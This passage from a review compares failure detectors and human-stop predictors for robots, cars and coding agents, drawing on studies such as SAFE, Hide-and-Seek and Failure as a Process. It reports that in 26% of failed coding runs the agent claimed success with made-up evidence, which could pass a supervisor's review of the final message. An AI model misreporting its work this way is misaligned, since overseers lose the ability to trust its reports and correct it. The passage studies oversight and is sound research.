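Teegavarapu and colleagues used the same settings of their lack-of-progress rule for three simulated tasks: lifting an object, moving a can and doing an assembly task. They hoped this would help the rule transfer to new tasks. But they chose the settings using data from all three, so the result shows only that one rule can fit several tasks. Fitting the rule to two tasks and trying it on the third would test directly whether it transfers.

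The rule may transfer badly to longer tasks, because it is less sensitive to setbacks far from the goal. A robot 10 steps from the goal triggers it by falling back about 19 steps, while a robot 100 steps away has to fall back about 56. Each new task would also need its own value estimate.

Researchers have tested failure detectors for robots more directly. *SAFE* (2025) presents a detector for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The detector estimates from the model's internal signals whether a run will fail. The researchers trained it on some tasks and tested it on others.

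They measured how often each method gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. On average across four simulated tests, one version of the detector did this 81% of the time on tasks from its training and 78% of the time on unseen tasks. A simpler method, which measured how close the robot's internal signals were to those of past successes and failures, fell from 80% to 67%. A developer who tested these methods only on familiar tasks would therefore find some of them equally good.

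Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, address a weakness in how SAFE learns. The training data show only whether a whole run failed, and SAFE applies that label to every step, including those before anything went wrong. Hide-and-Seek instead compares the most suspicious moment in a failed run with the most suspicious one in a successful run:

loss = max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run).

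With a margin m of 1 and highest scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is 0.7. Training then pushes the two scores further apart, and nobody has to mark when the failure began. In a failed run, a second loss raises the scores after the sharpest increase above the scores before it.

Park and colleagues tested both detectors. The table shows *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failed runs detected and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. Guessing would give 50%.

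| Test | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | Hide-and-Seek, seen tasks | Hide-and-Seek, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO simulator, OpenVLA model | 82% | 78% | 85% | 83% |
| LIBERO simulator, π0 model | 87% | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| VLABench simulator, π0.5 model | 79% | 64% | 86% | 71% |
| Real robot arm, cube tasks | 99% | 80% | 97% | 91% |
| Real robot arm, kitchen tasks | 78% | 88% | 97% | 97% |

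Hide-and-Seek usually loses little accuracy on unseen tasks, except on VLABench. There, with false alarms in 20% of successful runs, it would detect about 91% of failures on familiar tasks and 63% on unseen ones. The unseen tasks still used the same robot model and the same simulator or arm as the training tasks. SAFE acknowledges that it's unclear whether its detector would work on a different robot body, or on a real robot after training in simulation.

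The thresholds are harder to transfer than the scores. Both detectors set their thresholds using successful runs, with a mathematical limit on the share of future successful runs that trigger a false alarm. The limit holds only if future runs resemble those used to set the threshold. Runs of a new task may not, so developers should collect some successful ones before relying on the limit.

These results show that a detector can recognize failure on new tasks, but not that it can predict when a person would stop the robot, because neither detector learned from human stops. Both also depend on the internal signals of one robot model, so a developer who switched models would probably have to retrain the detector. The Pong blocker needed only the screen and the proposed action.

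### From robots and cars to software agents

Software agents change the agent, the task and usually the supervisor all at once. The differences below are typical rather than universal.

| | Robots and cars | Web and coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Physical motion limits the pace, but often can't be paused | Many actions within seconds, but software can hold each one back |
| Undoing an action | Often impossible after a collision | Often easy for file changes, but not for sent messages or payments |
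| Supervision | Usually live | Often after the agent has finished a turn |
| Visibility of errors | Often visible as they happen | Often hidden until a later check |
| Meaning of a stop | Danger, poor progress or a preference | A wrong action, a rejected plan, missing information or a preference |

Speed can make software easier or harder to supervise. Saunders and colleagues point out that a person can intervene only if the environment is slow enough for them to react, which rules out some physical tasks. A computer task can be slowed down, although this may make training too slow. A web agent, unlike a car approaching a junction, can wait an hour for permission to buy a plane ticket. But an agent that doesn't pause can finish before the user has read what it is doing.

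A missed stop does less harm when the agent's actions can be undone. Most of the problems that Tang and colleagues found in coding sessions only wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust. A robot that knocks over a glass can't undo it the way a developer can restore yesterday's files. Software agents lose this advantage when they affect something outside the project, for example by emailing a customer.

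The timing of supervision affects the labels. A driver usually takes over within seconds of the event that prompted it, but a developer who reviews a finished turn may object to something the agent did many steps earlier.

Stops also have different causes in different tasks. A driving model can learn that drivers take over when the car closes in quickly on another vehicle, but that signal doesn't exist for an agent editing a spreadsheet. Some causes are similar across tasks. People interrupt web agents that keep repeating a useless action, much as they take over from a robot arm that is making no progress. A measure of progress might therefore be useful in both settings, as long as it didn't count work that only looks useful.

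### Coding errors that show too late

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how long coding agents' errors stay hidden. They examined 1,184 failed runs by seven language models on tasks in a computer terminal. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked each run. The labels marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never got back on track, and the first visible sign of trouble.

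In one run, the agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. The last column of the table, which is not part of the study, shows the labels that would result if a supervisor stopped the agent at the first error message.

| Step | What happened | Label in an intervention log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The command to enter the repository failed without a message, and the agent assumed it had worked | 0 |
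| 6 | The agent began building the site in the wrong folder and never reconsidered | 0 |
| 7–22 | It wrote the pages without any error message | 0 |
| 23 | The version-control program reported that the folder wasn't a repository | 1 |

A predictor trained on such logs would learn that error messages lead to stops and that step 2 was acceptable. Even if it matched the supervisor perfectly, it would flag this run 17 steps after the agent had committed to the wrong folder. Labelling the five steps before each stop as warnings, a common remedy for late stops, wouldn't help here because all five come after that point.

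Delays like this appear to be common. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and half were beyond recovery by around step 12. Among runs with a visible sign of trouble, the median first sign came at around step 16. Subtracting these medians doesn't give the typical delay, because each median can come from a different run. The first two are about five steps apart, but the median time for recovery was one step, and 39% of decisive errors left no time at all.

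No human supervised these runs, so the study contains no stops. The claim that a stop predictor would fire late is therefore an inference. An experienced developer watching closely might have noticed at step 2 that the command had produced no output. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether another language model could detect failures in time. The model read the beginning of each run and judged whether the agent had already passed the point of no return. Its positive judgments were right 82% of the time, but it identified only 18.2% of the runs that had passed that point when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. It flagged only 3.7–8.7% of failures before the point of no return.

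The requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them. Recognition of those failures rose from 3% to 22%, while recognition of problems with the computer environment rose from 38% to 42%. A stop predictor for software should therefore read the original request as well as the agent's recent actions. Code can be well written and still not do what was requested, whereas a robot's camera may show that it is leaving the sidewalk.

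Stopping the agent at every error would be a poor alternative because it would interrupt many agents that were about to fix the problem themselves. In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it, typically within five steps.

Reviewing the result later can also miss failures. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with made-up evidence, usually starting at or after the point of no return. A supervisor who reads only the final message could approve a run that failed long before, and the approval would enter the training data as a 0.

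A late stop can still be useful in software, because "beyond recovery" means only that the agent didn't recover by itself. In the website example, a developer could restore the files from before step 2 and run the agent again in the right folder, whereas a car's collision can't be undone. Stopping would also save computing time, since agents that kept repairing the wrong problem continued for a median of 21 steps.

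HiSentinel's hindsight labels avoid some of this delay because they mark the action at which an intervention would have helped. That action is a better target for preventing failures than the moment when a person noticed the problem.

### What developers can reuse

The prediction task can be defined for browser and coding agents much as it is for robots. Developers only need to decide what counts as one step, such as a single tool call or a whole turn.

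The method for choosing a threshold also works for another agent, supervisor or task, but the threshold needs to be recalculated. If a missed stop wastes three minutes of a developer's time and a call takes 20 seconds, the threshold is 20/180, or 11%, compared with 1.1% for the robot, where a missed stop wastes 30 minutes. If the call comes so late that it saves only one of the developer's three minutes, the threshold rises to 33%.

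The known biases of intervention logs also affect logs from software agents. The usual remedies, such as checking random unflagged steps, can be used there too because they don't require cameras or steering data. They are especially important for coding agents because many of these agents' errors stay hidden.

The trained sidewalk network of Kahn and colleagues needs a camera image and a series of planned headings, and a coding agent provides neither. Saunders, Guo, Teegavarapu, Park and their colleagues did not train a predictor on robot or driving stops and then test it on a software agent. Neither did *SAFE* or *Learning When and How to Intervene*, so these results provide no direct evidence that such a predictor would work.

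For a fair test, researchers would first have to describe the robot and software logs in the same terms, such as repeated actions, recent progress and whether the next action can be undone. They could then train one predictor on robot stops and another on a small number of software stops, and compare them on new software sessions. If the predictor trained on software stops did just as well, the robot data would have offered no advantage.

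Time savings measured with robots can't be assumed to hold for software either. In the ThriftyDAgger experiment, people took control of a simulated arm that waited for them and always did the same task. A developer called to a coding agent may have to read several files before deciding what to do. Neither the HiSentinel tests nor the user study by Guo and colleagues measured human time. To measure savings, researchers would have to add up the time developers spend reading, answering and repairing, and compare the totals with and without the predictor.
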